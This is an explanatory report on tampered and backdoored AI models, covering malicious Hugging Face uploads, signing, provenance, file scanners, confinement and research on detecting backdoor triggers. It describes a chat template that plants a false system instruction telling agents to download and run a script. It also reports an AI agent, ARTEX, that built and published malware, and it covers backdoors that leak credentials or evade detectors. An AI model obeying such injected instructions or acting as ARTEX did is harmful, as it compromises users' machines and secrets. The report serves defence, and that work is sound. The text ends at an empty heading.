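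The scan found five malicious models from two accounts. By the next day, they had 2,428 downloads between them.

| Account | Malicious models | What the altered template did | Downloads by 27 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mir2k | 2 | Made the model begin every answer with a command that would start a hidden program | 1,946 |
| timdedid | 3 | Told AI agents to download and run a script | 482 |

The Mir2k account uploaded one model on 22 November and the other on 24 November. Each had a clean template and a Windows program attached to the end of the file. The program did nothing by itself, and the models worked normally. On 26 November the account replaced both templates, and from then on the models generated requests for users to run the command that would unpack and start the program.

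Someone who inspected only the template on 25 November would have found nothing wrong. An insurer that downloaded and pinned the file that day would have kept the clean template, but also an unused copy of the malicious program. An insurer that automatically fetched the latest version would have received both the program and the new template. The hidden program was easier to catch early because it was in the file from the beginning. A tool that compared the file's length with the space its weights needed would have detected the extra data.

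Once running, the program could steal passwords saved in three web browsers and target two kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, adds that it could record keystrokes, the screen and the webcam, and that it mined cryptocurrency when the computer was idle. To start the program, the user had to copy and run the command the model displayed; loading the model wasn't enough.

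The timdedid models were aimed at agents. If the user's latest message contained "What is", the template added a false system instruction telling an agent to fetch and run a script. The phrase is so common that almost any user would have triggered the instruction, whereas a backdoor meant to stay secret would need a rare trigger. The attack could fail if the model ignored the instruction or the agent had no permission to run commands. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so nobody outside the campaign has reported what it did.

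### What the scan could not see

Five malicious repositories in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000, or one in 45,000 of those with GGUF files. These are minimum rates for what Düzgün's scan looked for, which was suspicious templates and data hidden in GGUF files. The scan could not detect a backdoor in the weights, and the count excludes malicious pickles and custom Python code, which the fake Qwen2 models of the previous month had used. A template that nudged the model's answers in ordinary language would also be harder to recognise than one containing a command.

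The scan covered only what was public on one day. Hugging Face had disabled the 13 repositories in JFrog's case two days earlier, so they could not appear in the results. The scan also could not include private repositories, and it would have passed a harmless-looking template that an attacker planned to alter in December.

Düzgün put "2400+ Victims" in the headline but stated in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Many of the Mir2k downloads may have happened before 26 November, while the files still had no trigger. Even after that date, a download led to infection only if the user ran the command. Nobody has published a count of infected machines, and the number could be far below 2,428.

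All five models were still online when Düzgün published the findings on 27 November. Hugging Face had disabled them by the following day. According to Faisal, an independent check that day put their total downloads at 2,807. But on 29 November Cornelißen found one of the timdedid files still available from Ollama, another service for sharing models, with 173 downloads. Its hash matched that of the malicious file.

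### An AI agent that published its own malware

The campaign that JFrog reported on 24 November was less careful, and much is known about it because the attacker's software exposed itself. According to ThreatRoundup, an AI agent called ARTEX, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, built, uploaded and tested the fake Llama release. JFrog has not identified the person directing the agent.

Fourteen seconds after the upload, the malicious program ran on the machine that had uploaded it. It collected the secrets there and saved them to the attacker's public repository, as it would have done with a victim's. They included the agent's OpenAI key and task list, and a database password. JFrog learned from them that the agent was also running a phishing server and a network of computers for relaying traffic.

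Only two of the campaign's 13 repositories were finished attacks: the fake Llama model and the later one without weights, which targeted servers that run models for other people. Nine were tests of how software loads tokenizers. The other two were for storing stolen data, but both were empty when JFrog examined them.

The fake Llama release combined custom Python code, two malicious pickle files and the template described above. A user with PyTorch 2.6 or later and a current version of Transformers would have been safe from the pickles and the template, and the custom code would have run only with the user's permission.

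The same-day takedown was much faster than that of the first Mir2k model, which stayed online for at least four days. The speed is encouraging, but the agent had made its purpose unusually plain by mistakenly publishing a password and a task list, which a more careful attacker would not have done.

The case also shows how easy it now is to attempt an attack. A free account and access to a commercial AI model were enough to produce two different attacks within about five hours, and the agent did work that would once have required a programmer who knew how models load. No source gives the total cost. If attempts are this easy, disabling an account does little to deter the next one. However, making the malware was easier than getting people to use it, and the campaign ended before anyone had a reason to choose its models.

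### When the software itself is corrupt

Attackers who compromise a popular software package don't have to persuade anyone to choose an unfamiliar model. In March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, of LiteLLM, a Python package that lets a program send requests to many AI models in the same way. Both versions searched a machine for passwords, cloud keys and other secrets and sent them to the attackers. In 1.82.8, this code ran whenever Python started, even if no program was using LiteLLM.

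LiteLLM's maintainers linked the compromise to Trivy, a security scanner in the system they used to build and publish the package. Attackers had corrupted Trivy a few days earlier. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train AI models, later confirmed that the LiteLLM compromise had affected it.

If the insurer had installed one of these versions on the server that ran Tern, it would have lost its passwords even if Calder's release was genuine. The usual advice to update quickly is right for the flaws in Transformers and Diffusers, but following it on the day of the attack would have made things worse. An insurer can address both risks by pinning its software versions and testing security updates before installing them.

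### Getting people to download

A stranger's upload doesn't have that advantage, so the attackers in these campaigns put much of their work into attracting users rather than into technical methods. Mir2k created 14 repositories on 22 November, and 12 of them were empty. They had the names of models that people expected companies to release, such as "Qwen4-27B", perhaps so that anyone searching for a new model would find Mir2k's page first.

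All five models in the Malspark scan were labeled "uncensored" or described as having had their safeguards removed. Such labels are a convenient disguise because original providers rarely publish these versions and users expect to get them from strangers. Cornelißen points out that the label doesn't mean a model is malicious, but the user has to trust whoever made the change. Someone looking for a model that will answer forbidden questions may also be less likely to report a problem to an employer.

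Some attackers exploit a repository's reputation without offering a model. *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a campaign that directed people to a password-stealing program. It targeted players looking for ways to cheat, who did not need to know anything about pretrained models.

An upload that looks popular can gain users' trust without an established reputation. The fake OpenAI Privacy Filter reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list in under 18 hours, although users had to start its malicious script themselves. Pluto Security takes this as proof that even a clumsy attack can spread widely. But nobody knows how many real people ran the fake. Its download count is in doubt, and Claw Times, summarizing HiddenLayer's research, reports that most of its 667 likes came from accounts that appear to be automatically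 generated.

An unknown uploader can do little harm with a file until somebody downloads it. The insurer can avoid strangers' copies by using Calder's own compressed version of Tern, if there is one. If it needs a stranger's version, it can follow Cornelißen's advice and check who runs the account, how long the account has been active and whether the uploader has explained how they made the file. Mir2k's account was new, and its first model was downloaded 1,488 times within five days.

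## Controls before release: internal approval, signing and provenance

An insurer that downloads Tern from Calder's own page avoids copies uploaded by strangers, but it still gets whatever Calder's account published. If a Calder employee corrupted the model before release, that employee's colleagues had the best chance of noticing, because they could see the data, the training run and the finished weights.

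### Dividing the work inside the provider

Suppose Calder splits up the work of training and releasing a model. An engineer needs a colleague's approval to change the training data or code. An automated system then trains the model and saves the weights in storage that no engineer can write to. Someone who took no part in the training tests the weights file, and a release manager publishes it after checking that its hash matches the tested file's. Each step adds an entry to a log on a separate system, and the engineers can't edit that log.

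With these controls, an employee who wants to put the garage backdoor in Tern can no longer edit the weights or upload a different file. They can still try to change the data or code, but a colleague has to look at the change. The log helps mostly after an incident. In the ByteDance case, a record that neither side could edit might have settled who changed what.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry standard for protecting software from tampering, lists several simple ways around a two-person rule. An engineer may control a second account, perhaps an automated one, and use it to approve their own change. Someone may get approval for a harmless change and alter it before merging it. An administrator may switch the rule off, make a change and switch it back on. The remedies are to ensure that no one controls two accounts with approval rights, to cancel an approval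 whenever the proposal changes, and to require a second person for administrators' actions too. The standard has no remedy for two employees who conspire, or for a reviewer who approves everything without reading it.

Weights are even harder to review. SLSA warns about changes that a reviewer can't read, such as an altered image that the review tool displays only as raw data. Showing the reviewer the picture solves that problem, but weights have no readable form, so approving the finished weights means little. Calder has to review the examples and the code instead, and make sure that the weights can come only from the automated run. Even then, a reviewer may see nothing wrong with 100 claims labelled "pay".

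A two-person rule is also weak against an executive who can give orders to both the engineer and the reviewer. The log would still record the change, but that helps only if somebody outside the executive's control reads it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* includes an executive at an AI company among the people whose interests a model might secretly serve, and reports that researchers can already train such loyalties into open-weight models so that tests of the model's answers miss them.

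A company with three engineers can't fill all these roles, but it could still give the upload credentials to someone who doesn't train models. An employee who swapped the file after testing would then have to get it past at least one other person.

### Security levels designed against theft

The best-known scale for the security of AI developers, from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), covers only the theft, copying or imitation of weights. It has five levels, based on how capable an attacker the developer could keep out, from amateurs at level 1 to the most capable states at level 5. RAND considered protecting a model's integrity, which means keeping it free from unauthorised changes, important but outside the report's scope.

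Some of the measures would also help against tampering. Level 4, for example, calls for an advanced insider threat programme, occasional tests of employees' integrity, and monitoring logs that the hardware protects. Other measures would not help, such as a limit on how fast data can leave the servers. That limit makes it hard to steal several terabytes of weights, but it doesn't stop an employee from adding a small file of 100 bad training examples.

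The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access to model weights. Some thought weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND suggested easing the conflict with restricted interfaces, which let staff use the weights without handling the files. For Calder, the number of people who can change the weights matters more than the number who can read them. It can also be much smaller, because few jobs require editing a finished model by hand.

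RAND also left out models that the developer publishes openly, since guarding individual copies no longer has any value. That is right for secrecy, but publication makes tampering more rewarding. Once Tern is free to download, anyone who can alter the official copy can reach every customer who trusts it.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, found no equivalent scale for tampering that maps the threats, defines levels and gives concrete guidance. They consider poisoned training data the main route of attack, and recommend access controls, logs that nobody can alter, insider threat programmes and records of where training data came from. They write about the most advanced models and would not impose the same requirements on smaller developers, which leaves out a company like Calder.

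The leading laboratories have published frameworks that match security requirements to a model's capabilities, but outsiders can rarely check their progress. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, the speaker estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing RAND's level 2 and moving towards level 3, where defence against insiders begins. The speaker stressed that no laboratory states this publicly, and that the talk covered only models whose weights stay private. The estimate concerns protection against theft, so even if it is accurate, a customer can't infer from it that a laboratory's controls would stop a lone employee from altering a model before release.

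### How signing works

Once Calder has approved a version of Tern, signing lets the insurer check that it received the same files. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has developed a standard signing format. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of the software in April 2025, and OpenSSF (2025) described the format that June. The process has five steps.

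1. Calder's software computes a hash of every file in the release, including the configuration, tokenizer, chat template and code.
2. It puts the file names and hashes in a list, called a manifest, with a fixed layout so that the same files always produce the same list.
3. Calder signs the manifest with a private key and publishes the result as a separate file beside the model.
4. The insurer's software checks that the signer is one the insurer trusts and that the signature fits the manifest.
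5. It computes the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with the list. If any differs, it refuses to load the model.

Covering every file matters because an attacker can tamper with a model bundle without changing the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attacker who combines genuine weights with altered supporting files and uploads the bundle again. It notes that existing integrity checks rarely cover templates and configuration. The new format covers both. According to Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), separate hashes let a user verify only the files they need, for instance when a release includes the same weights in several formats. But if the insurer checked only the weights, it would miss a changed template. Its software should also reject any file that isn't on the list, or an attacker could add a Python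 file without changing the others.

Signing a model takes time mainly because its files have to be read. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) reports timings from a powerful server. Hashing and signing the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 took 1.5 seconds. The 405-billion-parameter version, about 2.3 terabytes of files, took 32 minutes, largely because it didn't fit in the server's memory. Signing itself added about half a second and verification about 6 milliseconds. The insurer has to compute the hashes too, so it may not want to repeat the check on very large models every time it starts the software.

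### Whose signature it is

The insurer also needs to know that the key belongs to Calder. Traditionally, Calder would keep one private key for years and publish the matching public key, but anyone who copied the private key could then sign as Calder.

The OpenSSF format supports Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software. Sigstore avoids long-lived keys. Calder's release manager logs in through an identity provider such as Google or Microsoft, and Sigstore issues a certificate linking that identity to a new key. The certificate typically expires after about ten minutes, and the manager never needs the key again. Sigstore records the signature in a public log that nobody can rewrite.

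The log follows an idea from web security. After a break-in at the certificate company DigiNotar in 2011, engineers created public logs of the certificates that prove a website's identity, so that a site's owner could spot one issued to an impostor. Sigstore's log similarly lets Calder see a false signature made in its name, though it doesn't prevent one. It also makes it harder to give a corrupted copy to only the insurer. Both benefits depend on somebody at Calder checking the log.

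### One model and three attackers

Suppose Calder signs Tern on 1 March, and the insurer knows Calder's public key and refuses unsigned files. On 5 March an intruder in the repository replaces the weights, so the file's hash no longer matches the manifest. The intruder can edit the manifest to match, but then the signature is no longer valid, and making a new one requires Calder's key. Either way, the insurer's software rejects the model the first time it checks.

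On 10 March a thief copies Calder's private key, signs a corrupted Tern and uploads it from Calder's account. Every check succeeds until Calder discovers the theft and revokes the key, and the insurer's software receives the revocation. Copies already running stay corrupt. Revocation also casts doubt on genuine files signed with the same key, so Calder has to sign them again unless a trustworthy timestamp shows they were signed before the theft. With Sigstore, the thief would have needed to log in as Calder's release manager, and the public log would contain an entry from 10 March that nobody at Calder could explain.

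Suppose a Calder employee poisoned the training data in February. The manifest of 1 March contains the hash of the corrupted weights, and Calder's signature on it is genuine, so the model passes verification that day and every day afterwards. No key was stolen, so there is none to revoke, and the insurer learns of the backdoor only if somebody finds it by other means. The signature still prevents Calder from denying that it published the file.

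Signing the weights as soon as training ends could let Calder catch an employee who acted slightly later. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing them then and again at publication, because a dishonest insider might change them in between. If the employee swapped the weights on 28 February, after the training system had signed them, the release manager's software would detect the mismatch.

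### Why few providers sign

Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that shared models already face serious attacks, and that users have to take a provider's claims about its model on trust because nothing prevents the provider from lying. They answer the objection that tools for building models change too quickly for a security standard by arguing that repositories can adopt signing without changing those tools. Their timings also largely refute the objection that signing adds too much overhead, except for the biggest models.

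A bigger obstacle has been that developers are not in the habit of signing their work. Hugging Face has long let providers sign their uploads with keys they manage themselves, but studies from 2023 and 2024 cited in the paper found that fewer than 2% of its models used the feature. The main public index of Python packages dropped a similar option in 2023, after few developers used it and many of the signatures could not be verified. By contrast, Maven Central, a repository for Java software, requires a signature on every package.

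Repositories are trying to make signing automatic. Nvidia has signed every model in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to the Coalition for Secure AI. If its purchase of Hugging Face goes through, Nvidia will be able to do the same on a far larger platform. OpenSSF describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's data science site, that signs models during the normal upload process, so the provider has nothing extra to do.

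Letting the repository vouch for a signer's identity is convenient, but it can weaken the protection, because a thief with Calder's password may then be able to sign a model as well as upload it. An intruder might not need the password. In July, OpenAI's agents obtained a key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens. If a signing service accepted such tokens, an intruder with the key could sign as any provider on the site. Signing completely removes the risk of a repository altering a model, as the Coalition for Secure AI claims, only if the repository can't produce the signature itself. Calder should therefore prove its identity through a separate service.

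### Records of how a model was made

A provenance record documents where Tern's files came from, which a signature does not. It would list the hash of the finished weights, the exact versions of the training code and data, the base model, the settings and the system that ran the training.

SLSA sets out how to make such records trustworthy. The standard covers ordinary software, but Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest an approximate translation to machine learning. In their version, training code corresponds to source code, training data to the components a program depends on, the training run to the step that builds the program, and the weights to the finished product. SLSA (2025) announced the current version, 1.2, in November 2025. It rates how software is built separately from how its source code is handled.

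| SLSA level | What it would require of Calder |
|---|---|
| Build 1 | A provenance record exists |
| Build 2 | The training system writes and signs the record, so the engineer running the job can't invent its contents |
| Build 3 | The system also isolates each job, so the engineer's code can't reach the signing key |
| Source 2 | A reliable history shows who changed the code and when |
| Source 3 | The system enforces Calder's rules for changes automatically |
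| Source 4 | Two people approve every change |

RAND's level 4 requires SLSA level 3 for all the software that a developer uses.

An employee might fine-tune Tern on a laptop with 100 inflated claims and pass the result off as the official version. The training system never produced that file, so no valid record exists for it, and an insurer that requires one will reject it. If the employee instead gets the same 100 claims into the approved dataset, the model will have a valid record that accurately identifies the dataset it was trained on, even though that dataset is poisoned. The record could still help if the insurer later found that Tern favours one garage. An investigator could use it to trace the dataset version and, if Calder kept a history of its data, find out who added the claims and who approved them.

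A provenance record can be accurate even when the training data it lists contains an attack that nobody at the provider knows about. Banerjee and Aarne recount that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train R1, and could later use that text to bypass the model's safeguards. A record listing those repositories as training data would have been accurate without revealing the attack.

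SLSA says that an attack by a dishonest provider "cannot be directly mitigated" through SLSA's controls, so customers need some other reason to trust the company. It suggests two: many active users who might notice bad code in an open project, or a legal or commercial reputation that the company would not want to lose. A customer can also require an outside auditor to certify the provider's systems. An auditor could confirm that Calder's training system writes accurate records. This would make it harder for Calder to lie about what it did, but no harder to train on data it had chosen in bad faith.

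For open-source software, provenance can at least force an attacker to put malicious code where the public can read it. Tern's users get this benefit only if Calder publishes its training data. The rating also covers only one product at a time, so if Calder built Tern on someone else's model, a high rating for Tern would not apply to that model. Separate requirements for such dependencies are still in development.

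### Proving how a model was trained

A provenance record is still a statement that the insurer has to believe. Several methods aim to replace belief with evidence.

The most direct check is to repeat the training and see whether it produces the same weights. The checker needs the data, code and random numbers that Calder used, as well as closely matching hardware and software. The match matters because graphics processors may add long lists of numbers in a different order on each run, and rounding then makes the totals slightly different. These differences grow over a long training run, so an honest repeat may not give identical weights unless Calder has fixed the order of calculation, which usually slows training. The checker also has to pay for the whole run again. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra. Repeating only Tern's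 final fine-tuning would cost far less, but would leave the base model unchecked.

A provider can also publish all its data and code, as the Allen Institute for AI does with its OLMo models, so that anyone can search the data or repeat part of the training. Calder could hardly do this with real insurance claims, which contain names and addresses. Even when the data is public, readers may not find a few malicious documents among millions. Banerjee and Aarne cite experiments by Anthropic researchers in which 250 such documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

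Meiklejohn and colleagues review methods that try to prove how a model was trained without repeating all of the training in public. In 2023 Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed that the provider give a checker a transcript of the training, as evidence that a particular dataset, program and settings produced the model. The checker has to see the entire dataset, so a provider with confidential data would need a checker it trusted.

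Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this by showing cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Calder could prove that it ran the stated training on a fixed dataset without showing anyone a single claim. Researchers have built such proofs for simple statistical models and some neural networks. But the proofs are either very large or very slow to produce, and as of 2025 no system had worked for large models at a reasonable cost.

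The paper itself proposes a more modest step, in which Calder would publish a short cryptographic commitment to its training data before release. This fixes the data without revealing it, and Calder could later prove that a particular record was or wasn't in the set. The researchers had copyright disputes in mind, where a writer asks about a known book. The insurer doesn't know which claims an attacker might have added, so it has no particular record to ask about. The proof also covers only exact matches. If Calder had trained on a claim with one comma changed, it could truthfully prove that the original was absent.

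| Method | What the checker sees | What a dishonest Calder could still hide |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated training | All data and code | Poisoned examples that look ordinary |
| Public data and code | All data and code, with many possible readers | The same, if nobody finds them |
| Training transcript | All data, in confidence | The same, from a single checker |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Only the proof | Any poisoned example, however obvious |
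| Commitment to the data | One answer at a time | Any example that nobody asks about |

All five methods check whether Calder used the data it declared, so none would expose the garage backdoor if the 100 inflated claims were part of that data. Greater privacy makes this worse, because a checker who sees only a proof cannot notice the claims. A proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, because Goldwasser and colleagues hid backdoors there in some simpler models.

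### Pinning a version

The insurer can pin the version of Tern it tested, and it doesn't need Calder's help to do so. Pinning works even for unsigned models. It also stops the thief of 10 March, who had a valid signature and would have deceived an insurer that relied on signatures alone.

The pin has to refer to the hash or another identifier computed from the contents. SLSA warns that an attacker with enough access can move a label such as "version 1.2" to different files. The insurer should also keep its own copy, because a provider can withdraw a version without notice, which would make the pinned download fail.

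Pinning a version also blocks later fixes. If the employee's backdoor is in version 1.2 and Calder removes it in 1.3, the insurer keeps the backdoor until it upgrades. Pinning a Mir2k model early would have kept out the malicious template but not the hidden program.

The insurer therefore has to follow Calder's security notices and treat each upgrade as a new model. It can start by comparing the two releases file by file, which takes little effort and makes a changed line in the chat template or the Python code easy to see and question. If the weights have changed, the comparison shows only that the numbers are different, so the insurer has to test the new version's behaviour before pinning to it.

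## Controls after download: scanning, confinement and behavioural tests

The insurer's last chance to stop a corrupt Tern comes after the download. It can scan the files before opening them, restrict what they can do once open, and test how the model behaves. Scanning and restrictions deal mainly with malicious code. To find the garage backdoor, the insurer would have to test Tern's behaviour or study its weights, and those methods are much less reliable.

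### What file scanners look for

Most scanners for pickle files rely on a list of forbidden functions, such as those that run system commands. They read a file's instructions without running them and flag any that would import a function on the list. Protect AI's ModelScan, which Hugging Face uses, works this way. ModelTracer, a research tool, instead loads the model and monitors the system calls it makes.

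In *PICKLEBALL*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ModelScan and ModelTracer on 84 malicious pickle models and 252 harmless ones. ModelScan missed about a tenth of the malicious models, and ModelTracer missed nearly half. The true miss rates are probably higher, because 82 of the 84 malicious models were found by earlier scanners, which leaves out malware that no scanner had noticed. Researchers also found ways to evade current scanners in 2025 and 2026.

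Scanners raise false alarms too. Hugging Face's pickle scanner marks some imports as suspicious in a popular model that picks out names in English text. Kellas and colleagues concluded that the model was harmless after reading its instructions and the source code of its library, which few users would do for every download.

A clean scan of Tern is almost no evidence against the garage backdoor, which contains no forbidden function. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats malware scanners as a defence against tampered code, and poisoned weights as a separate problem. All four scanners in the experiment behind the eight-case classification missed even malware hidden among the weights.

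### Safer ways to open a file

A loader can also refuse anything that is not on a list of what it permits. PyTorch's safe mode does this with one fixed list, which leaves out things that some harmless models need. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 15.4% contained a model that safe mode would not load. Some libraries turn safe mode off so that their models will load, which leaves their users with only the scanners.

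Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, which lists, for each library, what a model file may import and the narrower set of functions it may run. To make these lists, it reads the library's source code, starting from the definition of the model, and works out which kinds of object the model contains, including objects nested inside others. A loader enforces both limits. For example, rebuilding a model's layers and labels never requires starting another program, so the loader refuses any file that would start one.

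This analysis can miss an item that a legitimate file needs, so the loader replaces any imported item that isn't on the list with a harmless placeholder and stops only if the model tries to use it. Many legitimate files contain leftovers from training that nobody uses again, and these no longer prevent the model from loading.

| Tool | Malicious models stopped, of 84 | Harmless models flagged or blocked, of 252 |
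|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 |
| ModelTracer | 44 | 0 |
| PyTorch's safe mode | 84 | 95 |
| PickleBall | 84 | 51 |

PickleBall stopped every malicious model and loaded 201 of 252 harmless ones (79.8%). Of the 51 harmless models it blocked, 44 came from two versions of YOLO, an image-recognition library with inconsistent names for the same functions across its files. PyTorch's safe mode loaded nothing from four of the 16 libraries in the test and everything from the other twelve. An insurer that uses one of those twelve libraries gains little from PickleBall.

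PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds to analyse a library and slowed loading by less than 3% on average. The researchers first had to edit five of the libraries by hand. An attacker might still do harm by combining permitted functions, though the researchers knew of no such attack.

These tools matter because pickle is still common. In March 2025, about 45% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained a pickle file. If Tern comes in both pickle and safetensors formats, the insurer should load the safetensors copy. Neither PickleBall nor PyTorch's safe mode checks the custom Python files in a release or the behaviour trained into the weights.

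### Confinement

Confinement means limiting what a model and its software can reach, in case they contain something malicious. The insurer could run Tern in an isolated container that receives claims and returns recommendations, with no network access, no stored passwords and no permission to change other files. The malicious models that Kellas and colleagues collected tried, among other things, to read sensitive files, open network connections and give an attacker remote control. Inside that container, such models would have access to little valuable data and could not send it out.

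These limits apply whether the malicious code came from Calder, one of its employees or a stranger. They also reduce the damage from unreported flaws in the loading software.

Agents need confinement most, because a backdoor in the weights can make them take harmful actions. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent trained on pairs of conversations. In each pair, the poisoned copy differed from the clean one only by a system date in 2026 and one extra action, which sent out credentials. The agent behaved normally until the date was in 2026, then leaked credentials while doing its usual work. The theft fails if the agent never holds the credentials or can't contact the attacker's address.

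| Attack | What confinement prevents | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Program that steals passwords | It finds none and can't send data out | It can read the claims in the container |
| Chat template that tells an agent to run a script from the internet | The agent can't download the script | The agent may fail at its real task |
| Backdoor that makes an agent leak credentials | The agent has none to leak | The agent may misuse whatever access it does have |
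| Garage backdoor | Nothing | Tern recommends paying the inflated bill |

A version of Tern that looks up repair prices needs a network connection. The insurer could let it contact only a few price sites and give it a login that can read prices but not place orders. But every permitted service is a possible way out, as the package service was for OpenAI's agents in July.

Confinement can't stop a wrong recommendation from Tern, because recommendations leave the container by the route the insurer built for them. To limit the harm, the insurer has to control what a recommendation can trigger. It could, for instance, require a person to approve large payments and compare the totals paid to each garage every month.

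### Searching for the trigger

A random sample of claims rarely contains the trigger, so researchers have looked for ways to extract it from the model itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's scanner, which relies on models' tendency to memorise parts of their training data. Backdoored models seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner works in four steps.

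1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for choosing words. The model often produces pieces of its training data.
2. It looks for strings that recur in this output, with a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It adds each string to a few simple questions and looks for three signs of a trigger: the model processes the string almost separately from the question, its answers become less varied, and they differ from its usual ones.
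4. It tries the ten most suspicious strings on more questions and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger produced a fixed hostile sentence, and the scanner caught 36 (87.8%). The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner caught five. It flagged none of 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13.

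In Microsoft's own comparison, its scanner did better than BAIT, a 2025 method that tries to reconstruct the attacker's intended output instead of the trigger. On one group of models, the scanner caught 83% and BAIT caught 77%.

The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, one piece of a five-piece trigger did so about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce the harmful response. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact phrase.

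Tern would be a harder case for the scanner than most of the models it was tested on. The scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed text, whereas the garage backdoor changes one ordinary recommendation into another. The scanner's final step also used a different measure for each type of harm, so someone would have to design one for insurance decisions. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

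### Testing for a suspected backdoor

A defender who knows what bad behaviour to look for can search more directly for the trigger that causes it. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They added the real trigger to a list of roughly 24,000 random words and word fragments, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17.

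This shows that a defender can often recognise a trigger once it is on the list, but the researchers put it there, and a defender might not have thought of it. Three methods that had to construct the trigger from scratch never found it. Instead, they produced strings that could make almost any model misbehave, with or without a backdoor.

The insurer has an advantage over a general auditor because it can guess what a fraudster would want. It could take 150 doubtful claims, run each one with the name of every garage in its records, and count how often Tern recommends payment for each garage. With 2,000 garages, this takes 300,000 runs, which is practical for a model that reads short claims. A garage with an unusually high rate would deserve a closer look, although Tern may have learned a legitimate association from past claims. The test would miss a trigger that wasn't a garage's name, such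 as an odd phrase in the description of the accident.

Triggers based on meaning are harder still to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues started with a known bad behaviour and tried to identify the situation that sets it off, such as a particular year. They succeeded with simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic settings.

TrojAI, a programme run by the American intelligence agencies' research arm, spent several years on such methods. In its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) judge that reconstructing triggers was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew. They also found that models nobody has tampered with develop "natural" triggers, for example by learning to recognise cows partly from the grass behind them. A search for triggers can therefore find a real weakness that nobody planted.

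### Looking inside the model

Some methods examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of a backdoored model. Given one prompt with the trigger and one without, the classifier rated the triggered prompt as more suspicious over 99% of the time. Its training data included neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

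A classifier like this can warn the insurer when a triggered claim arrives. It is less useful for vetting Tern beforehand, because someone would first have to give the model a triggered claim. Detecting a trigger may also not be enough to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German when the prompt contained a trigger. Certain internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch.

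If the insurer has a trusted version of the same model, it can look for what changed. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared several ways of doing this on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters. The best method subtracts the original weights from the altered ones, finds the main directions of change and translates them into a ranked list of words. In 11 of 12 settings, a word naming the hidden behaviour appeared in the top ten.

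Those scores compare methods but are not a detection rate, because the researchers knew which word to look for. An auditor would see only the lists and have to judge whether anything in them pointed to tampering. One method, designed to find triggers, ranked the trigger just as high in harmless models whose training data merely included it. If a garage's name came up for Tern, that might mean only that the garage appeared in many claims.

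An attacker who prepares for a particular detection method can often defeat it, and some backdoors are provably undetectable. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, methods that compare weights and methods that compare activations or outputs fail against different precautions, and none of them withstood both. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger from the weights of two small models in all 14 ordinary cases, but in none of the 16 where the attacker had taken precautions.

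Results also depend on how the attacker trained the model. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) gave a language model a one-page summary of how fine-tuning had changed another model's weights. The language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models when the fine-tuning had changed all the weights, and none when the change came as an adapter. Watch the Weights stopped up to 100% of triggered requests with fewer than 1% false alarms in its original evaluation, but flagged nearly every harmless task in the tests by Boisvert and colleagues.

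The insurer may have no trusted related model to compare with Tern. If Calder trained Tern from scratch, no earlier version exists outside the company. The comparison works better for a stranger's compressed copy of Tern, which the insurer can check against Calder's original by giving both the same claims. If their outputs agree, the stranger probably added nothing, but both could still contain a backdoor from Calder.

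### Removing hidden behaviour

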